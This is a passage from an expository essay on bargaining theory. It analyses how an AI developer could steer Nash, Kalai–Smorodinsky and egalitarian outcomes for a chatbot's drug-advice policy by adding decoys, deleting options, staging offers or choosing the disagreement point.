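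Group 1 can still lose on a finite menu if the added policy wins. Suppose the menu contains only R and an improved version of P worth (8.2, 4.1), which wins. Adding Q leaves the ideal point unchanged, but Q becomes the winner and Group 1's payoff falls from 8.2 to 6. With lotteries, adding Q would change nothing, because the groups could already reach a compromise slightly better than Q by mixing R and the improved P.

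*Maximin Relative Improvement* summarizes individual monotonicity as "more options help every group," which overstates the guarantee. Its own comparison of bargaining rules lists Kalai–Smorodinsky as violating strong monotonicity, the condition that enlarging the feasible set makes no group worse off.

In that paper's application, a group's best case is the accuracy it would get from the predictor in the permitted class that suits it best. Whoever chooses the class therefore also chooses the ideal point. The researchers calculated the ratio of one group's possible improvement to the other's in 400 income-prediction problems, covering the 50 US states, four predictive features, and groupings by sex or race. The ratio ranged from 0.04 to 3.48. For groupings by race, the ratio was extreme in 86% of states when the feature was householder status and in 50% when it was marital status. A designer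 who replaces one feature with another may therefore change how much accuracy each group can claim.

### Which deletions cannot change the outcome

Deleting R shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates Nash's IIA, but it does satisfy a weaker version. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, reports that Roth proposed it in 1977 in response to criticism of IIA. The weaker condition is:

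If T contains S, c(T) lies in S, and S and T have the same ideal point, then c(S) = c(T).

If policies are deleted from a finite menu but the ideal point stays the same, each remaining policy still gives every group the same fraction of its best possible gain, so the old winner still has the highest score. A developer that must keep the winner and each group's favorite policy therefore cannot change the outcome by deleting other policies. If the developer allows lotteries, it must also keep every policy used in the winning lottery or in a lottery that gives some group its best result. Under the Nash solution, keeping the winner is enough to preserve the outcome.

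A losing policy can change the outcome only by changing the ideal point, and on a finite menu it does that only if it becomes some group's favorite. A search for decoys can therefore start with the groups' favorites. But a ban on deleting favorites would also protect decoys already on the menu. Once the developer has listed X, X is Group 1's favorite, so the ban would keep X on the menu and P in first place.

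In *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, Xu and Yoshihara (2004) assume free disposal but not convexity. They prove that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that satisfies the weaker condition, weak efficiency, insensitivity to units, and a strong form of symmetry requiring equal utilities in every symmetric problem. In response to the criticism that the rule compares outcomes inconsistently, they show that its choices fit a single ranking among problems with the same ideal point. The ranking can change when the ideal point does, as when X reverses the order of P and Q.

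The Nash solution and the rules that Nakamura places between the two also satisfy the weaker condition. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (Rachmilevitch, 2010) singles out Kalai–Smorodinsky on convex sets by also requiring that a party's payoff rise whenever its own disagreement utility does, unless both parties can have their best outcomes at once.

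### Should best cases count?

Defenders of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can reply that a fair rule should respond to best cases. Roth describes the ideal point as reflecting the parties' potential aspirations. A group's concession is the difference between its best case and what it gets, and the rule makes these concessions proportionally equal where it can. The philosopher David Gauthier used a similar measure to test whether a compromise is fair.

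On the original menu, each group concedes a quarter of its greatest possible gain by accepting Q. If X is a real possibility, Group 1 would concede 10 out of 16, or 62.5%, by staying at Q, while Group 2 would still concede 25%. Under P, each would concede half. After R is deleted, each group concedes one-seventh under the new lottery.

Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* gives an everyday case in which best and worst outcomes provide a natural standard. Three colleagues share one repairman, and their computers need 1, 4 and 5 hours of work. A lottery over the order of repairs can give everyone the same expected wait of 7.1 hours, but the person with the one-hour job then goes first only 10% of the time. If all orders are equally likely, the expected waits are 5.5, 7 and 7.5 hours, each halfway between that person's shortest and longest possible waits.

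In Moulin's example, the lengths of the jobs determine the best cases, so nobody can change them by proposing an imaginary schedule. On a menu of AI policies, the developer decides which best cases to list. X moves the outcome even if the developer could not build it or would never release it, and because X loses, nobody finds out whether the developer could or would have released it. The appeal to concessions justifies the move from Q to P only if Group 1 could have had X. A developer that relies on this defense should have to show that it could release every group's favorite policy, and commit to doing so if that policy won.

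## Does the egalitarian solution protect every group from a curated menu?

Adding policy X to the chatbot menu lowered Group 2's utility by two units under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, because X raised Group 1's best case. The egalitarian solution does not depend on best cases. It gives every group the largest gain that all of them can have at once. A theorem Kalai published in 1977 shows that, if free disposal is possible, adding options never makes any group worse off under this solution, and that hardly any other rule has this property. However, a list of AI policies does not normally allow free disposal.

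### Kalai's theorem

Economists call the guarantee strong monotonicity. Write cᵢ(S) for what a rule gives group i when the feasible set is S, and hold the disagreement point fixed. The condition is:

If T contains S, then cᵢ(T) ≥ cᵢ(S) for every group i.

Unlike individual monotonicity, this condition protects a group even when the other groups' best utilities change.

Under the egalitarian solution, no group loses when the feasible set S grows into a larger set T. Suppose the best equal gain in S is g. The outcome at which every group gains g is still feasible in T, so the best equal gain in T, which every group receives, is at least g.

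The other two rules do not give this protection. Suppose the developer allows lotteries and adds X, worth (16,1), to the original menu of P (8,4), Q (6,6) and R (4,8). The best lotteries now mix X with R, and the three rules set different odds for the mix.

| Rule | Without X | With X |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6,6) | (8.86, 5.17) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6,6) | (9.54, 4.77) |
| Egalitarian | (6,6) | (6.53, 6.53) |

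Kıbrıs presents a two-group version of the theorem for convex sets with free disposal. In this version, the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, weak efficiency and translation invariance. Translation invariance means that adding a constant to all of a group's utilities doesn't affect its gain. The groups' utilities must still be comparable.

The proof that no other rule qualifies resembles the one for Kalai–Smorodinsky. Take the menu of P and Q, with disagreement at (0,0).

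1. The feasible set contains the square with corners at (0,0), (6,0), (6,6) and (0,6). The square is symmetric, so its solution must be (6,6).

2. Put back the rest of the feasible set. By strong monotonicity, neither group may get less than 6.

3. No other feasible outcome gives both groups at least 6, so (6,6) is the solution.

The argument needs an extra step when the menu contains only P. The feasible set is then a rectangle with its outer corner at (8,4), and the best equal outcome is (4,4). The first two steps show that each group must get at least 4, but Group 1 could get more without reducing Group 2's share. Suppose a rule chose (5,4). If the developer then added an option worth (4.5, 4.5), the three steps above would force the rule to choose it, and Group 1 would drop from 5 to 4.5 because the menu had grown. A rule with the guarantee must therefore choose (4,4).

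Dropping symmetry allows other proportional solutions, which divide gains in a fixed ratio such as two to one. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, states a version of the theorem that combines conditions from the two rival traditions. A rule must be proportional if it satisfies Nash's IIA, a form of individual monotonicity, continuity and two milder requirements.

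A developer that uses the egalitarian rule with free disposal cannot edit the menu to help the harm-reduction workers while hurting the parents, because the two groups' gains always rise and fall together. To favor one group, it would have to change something else, such as the disagreement point. But it can still hurt both groups by deleting policies. Deleting Q and R reduces each group's utility from 6 to 4, and a developer that preferred to keep its present model could delete every policy that is much better.

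### Finite menus

Now suppose the developer allows no lotteries and cannot make the model worse for one group alone. If P is the only policy, the egalitarian rule chooses it and the groups get (8,4). If the developer adds Q, the rule chooses Q because the smaller of the two groups' gains is 6 under Q and only 4 under P. Group 1 then loses 2. A developer that favors Group 1 can delete Q from a menu of P and Q, which raises Group 1's utility from 6 to 8 and lowers Group 2's.

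The theorem avoids this only by treating P as worth (4,4). Adding Q then raises Group 1's utility by 2, but only because the rule had already discarded 4 units of it. To apply the theorem literally, a developer would have to release a version of P deliberately made worse for the harm-reduction workers. If the developer released P unchanged, adding Q could again make Group 1 worse off.

No rule that must choose from a finite menu can satisfy strong monotonicity in general. If only P is listed, the groups get (8,4), and if only R is listed, they get (4,8). When both are listed, strong monotonicity requires at least 8 for each group, which neither policy provides. A rule that is always efficient still fails when lotteries and free disposal are allowed, because it must still choose (8,4) from the first menu and (4,8) from the second.

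Free disposal matters more here than lotteries. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) allows non-convex sets but keeps free disposal, and the proportional solutions are still strongly monotonic. Carvalho reports that Roth extended the theorem to convex sets without free disposal. In that setting, the guarantee can require groups to give up even more, because the only outcome with equal gains may be disagreement.

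The finite version of the rule still protects the group that gained least under the old winner, because adding policies cannot reduce the winner's smallest gain. If the winner gives every group the same gain, as Q does, only a policy that gives every group more can displace it. Policy F, worth (13,3), beat Q under the Nash solution but loses here because its smallest gain is only 3. Decoys have no effect, apart from ties, because a policy's smallest gain doesn't depend on the other policies on the menu.

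The egalitarian solution gives less protection to a group that gains much more than the minimum. If P is the only policy and the developer adds one worth (4.1, 4.1), the solution selects the new policy, and Group 1 loses 3.9 while Group 2 gains 0.1.

Lexicographic versions of the egalitarian rule avoid waste by maximizing the smallest gain first, then the second smallest, and so on. With P alone and free disposal, such a rule gives each group 4 and then raises Group 1 to 8, since this doesn't reduce Group 2's gain. But adding Q moves the outcome from (8,4) to (6,6), which leaves Group 1 worse off, so the guarantee no longer holds. *The lexicographic egalitarian solution* (1988) characterizes the rule by efficiency, equal treatment of the parties and a restricted form of monotonicity.

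Roth's impossibility result for three or more groups used the weaker condition of restricted monotonicity and assumed both efficiency and symmetry. Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015) show in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* that the conflict remains without symmetry, so a designer cannot avoid it by letting the rule favor some groups.

### Offering the menu in stages

A menu-maker can also keep every policy on the final menu and change only the timing of the offers. Suppose the developer first offers only W, an unreliable early version of P worth (6,2). Both groups prefer W to no agreement, so they accept it. The developer then offers P, Q, R and lotteries over them. W stays in service if the groups cannot agree on anything better, so it is now the disagreement point.

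| Rule | After the first stage | After the second stage | Full menu at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6,2) | (8,4) | (6,6) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6,2) | (7.33, 4.67) | (6,6) |
| Egalitarian, with free disposal | (2,2) | (6,6) | (6,6) |

In the second stage, the Nash solution divides only what W left over. The utilities under W add up to 8 and those on the new menu to 12, so each group gains 2. Group 1 can now reach at most 8 without making Group 2 worse off than under W, and Group 2 can reach at most 6 without making Group 1 worse off. Their greatest possible gains over W are therefore 2 and 4, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each group two-thirds of its own. IIA doesn't prevent any of this because it applies only when the disagreement point stays fixed.

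The move fails under the egalitarian rule because free disposal reduces W to (2,2) in the first stage. If the groups adopt W itself instead, Group 1 starts the second stage four units ahead, and equal gains from there lead to (8,4), the same outcome as under Nash.

Group 2 would do better to refuse W, since the full menu would then give it 6. Rachmilevitch notes that parties may prefer not to sign an interim contract if it affects the final outcome. But Group 2 can protect itself this way only if the developer reveals the second stage before Group 2 accepts W.

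Kalai turned resistance to staging into a formal condition called step-by-step negotiations. Write c(S, d) for the solution when the feasible set is S and the disagreement point is d. The condition is:

If T contains S, then c(T, d) = c(T, c(S, d)).

The left side is the outcome when the groups bargain over T immediately. The right side is the outcome when they first bargain over S and then use the result as the disagreement point for bargaining over T. The egalitarian solution satisfies the condition because equal gains in each stage add up to equal gains overall.

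The condition also implies strong monotonicity for any rule that never leaves a group worse off than disagreement. The second stage uses c(S, d) as its disagreement point, so no group can end up with less than it would get from S alone.

Kalai used the condition to characterize the proportional solutions. Part of Rachmilevitch's proof of a related theorem shows why the ratio has to be fixed. Suppose two groups can divide 12 units of utility in any way, but the developer first lets them divide only 6. They then divide the other 6 from a new starting point, so a translation-invariant rule must give them the same shares as before. If Group 1 gets two-thirds of the first 6, it must also get two-thirds of 12. Repeating the argument with smaller steps shows that the shares must be the same for every amount.

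Strong monotonicity alone does not require fixed shares. *Bargaining Multiple Issues with Leximin Preferences* (Mármol and Ponsatí, 2006) draws on earlier work by Thomson and Myerson to describe a broader family of rules. Each rule follows a path chosen in advance, along which no group's utility falls, and selects the point where the path reaches the edge of the feasible set. The paper shows that these are the only efficient and strongly monotonic rules for sets whose edges have no flat stretches, where one group can always give up some utility to raise another's.

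Suppose the path gives Group 1 two units for each unit it gives Group 2 until they reach (4,2), and then gives them equal amounts. Dividing 12 units at once leads to (7,5). If the groups divide 6 units first, they reach (4,2), and if the path then starts again from there, dividing the other 6 brings them to (8,4). Such a rule protects groups when the menu grows, but the menu-maker can still steer the outcome by splitting the division into stages.

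Some interim agreements are harmless. In Rachmilevitch's main theorem, the parties don't yet know whether the feasible set will be S or the larger T, as when a developer is unsure which policies it will be able to build. Under a proportional solution, they can reach an interim agreement that is better than disagreement and doesn't change the final outcome in either case. Under the egalitarian rule, one such agreement is a policy that gives every group the same gain. Rachmilevitch also shows that the proportional solutions are the only ones that always allow such an agreement and meet three other standard conditions.

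### Settling issues one at a time

A theorem in Ponsati and Watson (1997), *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions*, seems to favor the Nash solution instead. Among two-party bargaining rules that satisfy efficiency, symmetry, insensitivity to units and a weak monotonicity condition, only the Nash solution gives the same outcome whether the parties negotiate several issues in sequence or all together.

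This result is consistent with Kalai's because the agreements take effect at different times. In Ponsati and Watson's sequence, nothing takes effect until the parties have resolved every issue. If they fail to agree on the last one, the earlier agreements lapse, so the disagreement point never moves. In Kalai's procedure, each agreement becomes the disagreement point for the next stage. If W lapsed whenever the second stage failed, the disagreement point would still be (0,0), and the Nash solution would be (6,6).

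Suppose the groups must also choose a link to appear below the chatbot's answers. Group 1 values a link to a drug-checking service at 6, Group 2 values a link to a parents' helpline at 3, and each values the other's link at 0. Utilities add up across the two issues, and the developer allows lotteries. If the groups settle both issues together, the Nash solution combines R, the refusal policy Group 2 prefers, with the drug-checking link Group 1 prefers, for utilities of (10,8).

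Now suppose the groups settle the answers first, but nothing takes effect until they have also chosen the link. If they look ahead, they can predict the final outcome of each first choice. These predicted outcomes are a subset of everything the groups could have agreed on together, and they include (10,8). By IIA, (10,8) still wins. Ponsati and Watson say their theorem offers a new intuition for Nash's condition.

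The result changes if the first agreement takes effect immediately and the groups cannot reopen it. Under Nash, they settle on (6,6) for the answers and then divide the value of the links as (3, 1.5), for a total of (9, 7.5). Both groups do worse than under (10,8) because they can no longer trade one issue against the other. Under the egalitarian rule, each group also gets less, 8 instead of about 8.67. Kalai's condition requires all of T to be available in the second stage, but closing an issue removes combinations from the menu.

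Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, found in a laboratory experiment that beneficial agreements depended critically on letting people make deals on bundles of issues. But bargainers may not choose the timing that Ponsati and Watson's theorem requires. In the model in *The Game of Negotiations*, the parties have different information and all prefer agreements to take effect as they are reached.

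Mármol and Ponsatí consider parties who do not add utilities across issues, such as people dividing paella ingredients who each need all the ingredients in fixed proportions. A group that judged a chatbot only by the area in which it served the group worst would have similar preferences. For such parties, bargaining over the issues separately or together gives the same worst-area results exactly when the bargaining rule is strongly monotonic.

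Ponsati and Watson also prove that the utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of utilities, is the only efficient and symmetric rule that gives the same outcome under all four bargaining procedures they study. Kıbrıs notes that this rule doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so an interim agreement cannot change its outcome. However, it gives little protection when options are added to the menu. On the finite chatbot menu, P, Q and R each total 12. Adding X, which totals 17, would make X the winner and leave Group 2 with only 1.

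*Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* (2021) shows that a weaker version of Kalai's condition, combined with several classical axioms, rules out everything except the egalitarian rule and a utilitarian rule restricted to outcomes that no group finds worse than disagreement. The egalitarian rule fails the further requirement of efficiency whenever all groups can have their best outcomes at once, because with P alone it would choose (4,4) instead of (8,4).

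### Many small steps

Developers often release models in versions, and the current version may stay in service while the groups negotiate the next. *Bargaining with an agenda* (O’Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2004) studies gradual bargaining of this kind. Its agenda is a feasible set that grows continuously over time, and each agreement becomes the disagreement point for the next.

They prove that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions lead to the same path of agreements as the steps become very small. Over a tiny step, the edge of the feasible set is almost straight, and the two rules agree on straight edges. The rate at which the groups can trade utility along the current edge determines how they divide each new gain. If giving up one unit of Group 2's utility would provide 12 for Group 1, Group 1 gains 12 times as much as Group 2. The only feature of the utilities that affects the path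 is how each group ranks the outcomes, so changing the units of utility doesn't change the path.

O'Neill and colleagues require the path to be consistent over time, so that restarting from any agreement on it leads to the same later agreements. They point out that this condition is much weaker than Kalai's because it takes the agenda as given. Kalai requires the same final outcome whichever smaller set comes first.

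A menu-maker who controls the agenda can therefore have a large effect. Suppose the groups can initially choose only lotteries between a policy worth (12,0) and one worth (0,1). With free disposal, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky both give (6, 0.5). The menu-maker then improves the second policy in tiny steps until it is worth (0,12), and the groups reach a new agreement after each step. Under both rules, the product (12 − u₁) × u₂ stays at 3 throughout, so the final agreement is about (10.27, 1.73). Group 1 receives most of the gain even though only Group 2 values the policy being improved. If the groups had seen the final menu at the start, both rules would have given (6,6). The egalitarian rule gives each group about 0.92 at first and 6 at the end, however many steps the menu-maker takes.

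## What changes when behaviors can be mixed, or when the developer sets the disagreement point?

Adding Policy X, the chatbot that adjusts its dosing advice to each user's weight and tolerance, cannot change the Nash outcome if the groups must choose a single policy, but it moves the outcome in Group 1's favor if they can mix policies. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) also applies only while the disagreement point stays fixed, so a developer that can move this point can change the outcome without changing the candidate policies.

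### What it would mean to mix policies

In the simplest lottery, the developer draws one behavior at random before release. The developer might instead have the chatbot follow P (frank answers) in a random half of its conversations and R (refusal) in the rest. The two arrangements are equivalent only if each group values the mixed chatbot at the average of its values for P and R. But a teenager who gets a refusal can start a new conversation, and three attempts give a seven-in-eight chance of at least one frank answer. The parents might therefore rate the mixed chatbot little higher than P.

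The developer could also vary the behavior by context, for example by having the AI give frank answers to verified adults and refuse everyone else. This is a new policy rather than a lottery over P and R, so each group has to value it separately from P and R. Both groups might prefer it to any random mixture of P and R if the harm-reduction workers mostly serve adults and the parents mostly worry about children.

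Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and let the theories bargain over what the person should do. In one example, a donor is torn between a poverty charity and an animal charity. If the value of a donation is proportional to its size, splitting the money and tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it are equally good under the Nash solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. If they are right, a developer should ask the groups to rate a mixture directly instead of averaging their ratings of its parts.

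Some models can be blended without randomness. *Maximin Relative Improvement* considers predictors whose error for each group is a convex function of their parameters. Averaging the parameters of two predictors therefore gives each group an error no higher than the average of its errors under the two, so the blend is at least as good for everyone as a lottery between them. The paper proves that, under this condition, lotteries add no efficient outcomes that a single predictor cannot achieve. The result does not carry over to the chatbot, because averaging the weights of a frank model and a refusing one might produce a model that neither group likes.

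Randomizing may also be unacceptable in itself. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes somebody who is 10% confident in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% confident in one that forbids it. In one version of the paper's approach, each theory gets a lottery ticket in proportion to the person's confidence in it, so the person pushes the man with a probability of 10%. One author finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The paper's alternative is to take whichever action the lottery makes most likely.

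### Adding and deleting policies with lotteries

If X is a candidate, a lottery between X and R can give Group 1 the same utility as Q does, while giving Group 2 about 6.83 instead of 6. All three rules choose lotteries between X and R, with the following odds.

| Rule | Outcome | Chance of X | Chance of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (8.86, 5.17) | 40% | 60% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (9.54, 4.77) | 46% | 54% |
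| Egalitarian | (6.53, 6.53) | 21% | 79% |

X alone has a Nash product of 16, compared with 36 for Q, but the winning lottery has a product of about 45.8. This is consistent with IIA, because adding X also adds every lottery that includes X, and the new winner is one of them.

Once lotteries are allowed, a developer who lists X must be prepared to release it under all three rules. The Nash lottery, for example, selects X 40% of the time. Without lotteries, a developer could list X as a bluff under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and never have to build it.

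Other bluffs still work under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Policy D, worth (10,1), did not change the outcome when the groups had to choose a single policy. With lotteries, it moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome from (6,6) to about (6.67, 5.33), because it raises Group 1's best utility from 8 to 10. The new outcome is a mix of P and Q, and no lottery that includes D reaches it. Lotteries make this rule more sensitive to small decoys because the outcome can shift gradually, whereas without lotteries it stays at Q until a decoy is large enough to change it. Adding D leaves the Nash and egalitarian outcomes at (6,6).

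If the groups can choose lotteries over policies, deleting Q changes none of the three outcomes. An even lottery between P and R is worth (6,6), the same as Q, so the feasible set stays the same. When the groups had to choose a single policy, deleting Q left P and R tied under Nash. With the disagreement point fixed, a developer cannot change the outcome by deleting a policy if some lottery over the others is at least as good for every group.

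If a compromise is better than any such lottery, mixing the other options cannot replace it. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, one option is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, another is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 0.7 to both. With equal confidence in the two theories, the Nash solution is the third option. Without it, the best outcome under Nash would be a coin toss between the other two, worth 0.5 to each theory.

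Splitting a decision into separate questions can remove a compromise in the same way. Another of their examples concerns a woman who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. One moral theory gives most weight to the question about money, and the other to the question about killing. If she treats the questions separately, each has only two answers, and the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an average value of 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one decision, she can follow each theory on the question to which it gives more weight, which has a value of 9 under both. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that her options should be all the plans she can decide on now, so she should consider the questions together. A developer that writes a separate menu for each question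 about a model's behavior would be going against this advice.

Allowing lotteries can change how much each group gets. Suppose the menu contains only R and the improved version of P, worth (8.2, 4.1). The Nash solution is the improved P if lotteries are prohibited, but a mixture worth about (6.31, 5.86) if they are allowed. A developer that favors Group 1 would therefore prohibit lotteries on this menu but permit them on the menu with X, where they raise Group 1's payoff from 6 to 8.86.

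The developer might also calculate a lottery and then release only its most likely policy, an alternative that Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest. When X is available, R is the most likely policy under all three rules. Group 1 would then get 4, down from the 6 it got before the developer added X, the group's favorite policy. Whether X helps or hurts Group 1 therefore depends on whether the developer draws from the lottery or releases its most likely policy.

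### Can a coin toss be better than both of its results?

Suppose the menu contains only P and R. Each has a Nash product of 32 and a smallest Kalai–Smorodinsky fraction of 0.5. A 50–50 lottery between them has a Nash product of 36 and a smallest fraction of 0.75, so both rules rank the lottery above either policy alone.

Peitler considers this preference irrational because, in the standard theory of choice under risk, a lottery's value is the average of its possible results, and an average cannot be higher than both of them.

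Peitler turns this into a condition called no benefit of randomization. If an option wins when lotteries are unavailable, it must still be among the winners when they become available. Under this condition, a developer could not make a winning policy lose just by permitting lotteries, although doing so might create ties. Peitler proves that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both violate the condition, and proposes instead adding up the fraction of its greatest possible gain that each group receives. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* extends the criticism to every bargaining rule that treats the parties symmetrically before the lottery is drawn.

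Defenders of the coin toss reply that fairness includes symmetry before the draw. P favors Group 1 and R favors Group 2, but an even toss gives both groups the same chance of being favored. Without a toss, Nash's symmetry condition splits into two requirements, as Xu and Yoshihara explain in a survey of bargaining without convexity. The weaker one requires a solution that selects P from a symmetric menu to select its mirror image, R, as well. The stronger one requires every selected policy to give the groups equal utility. A menu of P and R can meet only the weaker requirement, so whichever policy the developer releases, one group gets twice as much as the other.

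Peitler answers that the appeal of the toss comes from considerations the theory leaves out. People may value a public toss because they like being treated as equals, in which case the toss has a benefit that a secret lottery lacks. They may also see it as a way to break a tie, which is separate from deciding which options are best. Finally, a toss prevents a biased arbitrator from giving the prize to a favorite, but Peitler assumes the arbitrator is unbiased. To show that fairness does not require splitting the difference, he cites the American Arbitration Association, which says its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases.

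The assumption of an unbiased arbitrator is doubtful for an AI developer, which may prefer one group's policy for commercial reasons. If P and R tie and the developer is free to choose between them, it can choose its favorite every time. A public coin toss would prevent this, so it is useful here even if Peitler is right about ideal arbitrators.

### Moving the disagreement point

In most examples so far, disagreement has been worth (0,0). Suppose it is worth (2,0) instead, perhaps because the harm-reduction workers have a simple chatbot of their own to fall back on. The menu is still P, Q and R, with lotteries.

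The utilities on the edge of the feasible set add up to 12, so the groups have 10 units of gain to divide. The Nash and egalitarian solutions give each group 5, for an outcome of (7,5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves only to (6.29, 5.71). A better fallback helps Group 1 under this rule too, but it also cuts Group 1's greatest possible gain from 8 to 6, which reduces Group 1's share of the gains.

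The developer can often choose among several plausible disagreement points, such as releasing nothing, keeping the current model in service, or having the model refuse all questions about drugs. Suppose the current model is W, the unreliable early version of P. W is worth (6,2), and a bare refusal, without R's referral to a doctor, is worth (1,5).

| Baseline | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
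|---|---|---|---|
| No model (0,0) | (6,6) | (6,6) | (6,6) |
| Current model (6,2) | (8,4) | (7.33, 4.67) | (8,4) |
| Bare refusal (1,5) | (4,8) | (5,7) | (4,8) |

Under the Nash and egalitarian rules, changing the baseline moves the outcome from one end of the menu to the other. The effect on this menu is smaller under Kalai–Smorodinsky. If the baseline is R, R stays in place, because every other policy on the menu is worse for Group 2 and the parents can veto it.

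Keeping the current model is a realistic baseline if the developer would actually do so, but it preserves any advantage that model gives one group. Releasing nothing treats the groups alike in this example only because both value it at 0. Refusal is close to what the parents want, so it is not a neutral baseline, even though it sounds cautious.

A developer that stipulates the utilities at the disagreement point is choosing a row of the table above, and with it the outcome. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) does not regard specifying a disagreement point as a significant assumption, since one can simply stipulate the utilities there. That may be reasonable in a study of how people think about compromise, but the assumption is significant when a developer makes it.

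Groups can also end up with the baseline itself. In Ali's games, a single veto gave every group its fallback payoff. When the proposer did not see how many groups would gain from each plan, 54 of 60 games ended at the fallback rather than in an agreement. Showing the proposer these counts reduced the number to 29 of 60.

In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, the baseline is a simple predictor, such as one that assigns everybody the average income. If the designer can choose that predictor, the Kalai–Smorodinsky method leaves no group with worse predictions than the baseline, because it maximizes the smallest relative improvement and choosing the baseline would give every group an improvement of zero. A rival method, which minimizes the largest shortfall from any group's best case, ignores the baseline. For workers in North Dakota, with age as the only predictive feature, the rival method gave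 non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but left white workers worse off than the baseline, at −74%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky method gave both groups 57%.

If the groups have unequal weights, a fallback that is bad enough for the majority can cancel out its greater weight, because the majority has so much to lose from disagreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt weight each theory in the Nash product by the person's confidence in it, and a developer could weight groups by size in the same way. Suppose one group has 99% of the weight and the other 1%, and each values its favorite of two policies 1 unit above the other policy. The small group values the fallback exactly as much as the large group's favorite. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula implies that the small group gets its favorite for certain if the large group considers the fallback more than 99 units worse than the small group's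 favorite.

A developer could instead ask the groups what they would do if talks failed, but this gives them a reason to make threats. The groups may also never negotiate, if the developer calculates a solution from their ratings. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies a similar case, in which parties reach compromises without actually bargaining, so there is no breakdown of talks to use as the disagreement point. One candidate for that point is an equilibrium, in which each party does the best it can given what it expects of the others. Another is the threat point Nash proposed in 1953, for which the parties choose their disagreement actions to strengthen their bargaining positions. The paper shows that bargaining from the threat point can lead to outcomes worse than an equilibrium.

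### Baselines that depend on the menu

A developer might try to avoid choosing a baseline by deriving it from the menu, for example by using each group's lowest utility from any listed policy. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this option for moral theories, where nothing corresponds to a breakdown of talks. On the menu of P, Q and R, this method gives a baseline of (4,4), and Q wins under all three rules.

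If the developer adds X and does not allow lotteries, the baseline falls to (4,1), because X is worth only 1 to Group 2.

| Policy | Gains without X | Nash product | Gains with X | Nash product | Smallest fraction (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Smallest gain (egalitarian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4,0) | 0 | (4,3) | **12** | **0.33** | **3** |
| Q | (2,2) | **4** | (2,5) | 10 | 0.17 | 2 |
| R | (0,4) | 0 | (0,7) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
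| X | – | – | (12,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding X moves all three rules from Q to P, although none of them chooses X. X did not affect the Nash and egalitarian solutions when the disagreement point was fixed at (0,0), but it changes them when that point depends on the menu. With lotteries, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both become an even mixture of X and R, worth (10, 4.5). Group 1 then gets 10 instead of the 6 it would get without X.

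A policy can work as a decoy even if both groups dislike it. Suppose policy Z, with utilities of (2,−5), has the chatbot bring up drugs in unrelated conversations. Both groups prefer P, Q and R to Z, but adding Z to the original menu moves the baseline to (2,−5). P again wins under all three rules when the groups must choose a single policy. Including a policy that is terrible for the parents weakens their bargaining position, even if nobody would ever release it.

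Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recognize the problem in a footnote to an example about charitable grants. A donor is choosing among four proposals and is unsure whether animals matter morally. The table gives each proposal's value under a theory that counts all sentient creatures and under one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
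| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Painful experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

They argue that the rat experiments should make no difference to the choice among the other options. But the experiments do change that choice if we have equal confidence in the two theories and set the baseline at the worst listed values. Without the experiments, the baseline is (10,0) and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. Including them moves the baseline to (−50,0), and the Nash solution becomes giving cash.

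Their remedy is to take the worst values only from Pareto-efficient options. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) calls the resulting point the nadir point and describes it as a standard choice of disagreement point for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which "strongly depends" on that choice. The remedy excludes the rat experiments and policy Z, because other options are better for everybody, but it does not exclude X, which is efficient because no other policy gives Group 1 as much. A menu-maker could therefore still shift the disagreement point by adding a decoy that one group loves and the other hates.

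Another baseline gives each party control over its own share of the decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues use this for divisible resources such as a donor's money. In their example, one theory's half would go to a fertility program and the other theory's half to contraception. The two programs cancel out, so giving everything to a malaria charity is better according to both theories. For the chatbot, an equal division might mean drawing each group's favorite policy with probability one-half. On the original menu, this baseline is (6, 6), which leaves nothing to gain from bargaining. Adding X moves it to (10, 4.5), because Group 1 would use its half for X. That point is efficient, so it becomes the outcome under all three rules if the groups can use lotteries.

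### Letting the rule choose the baseline

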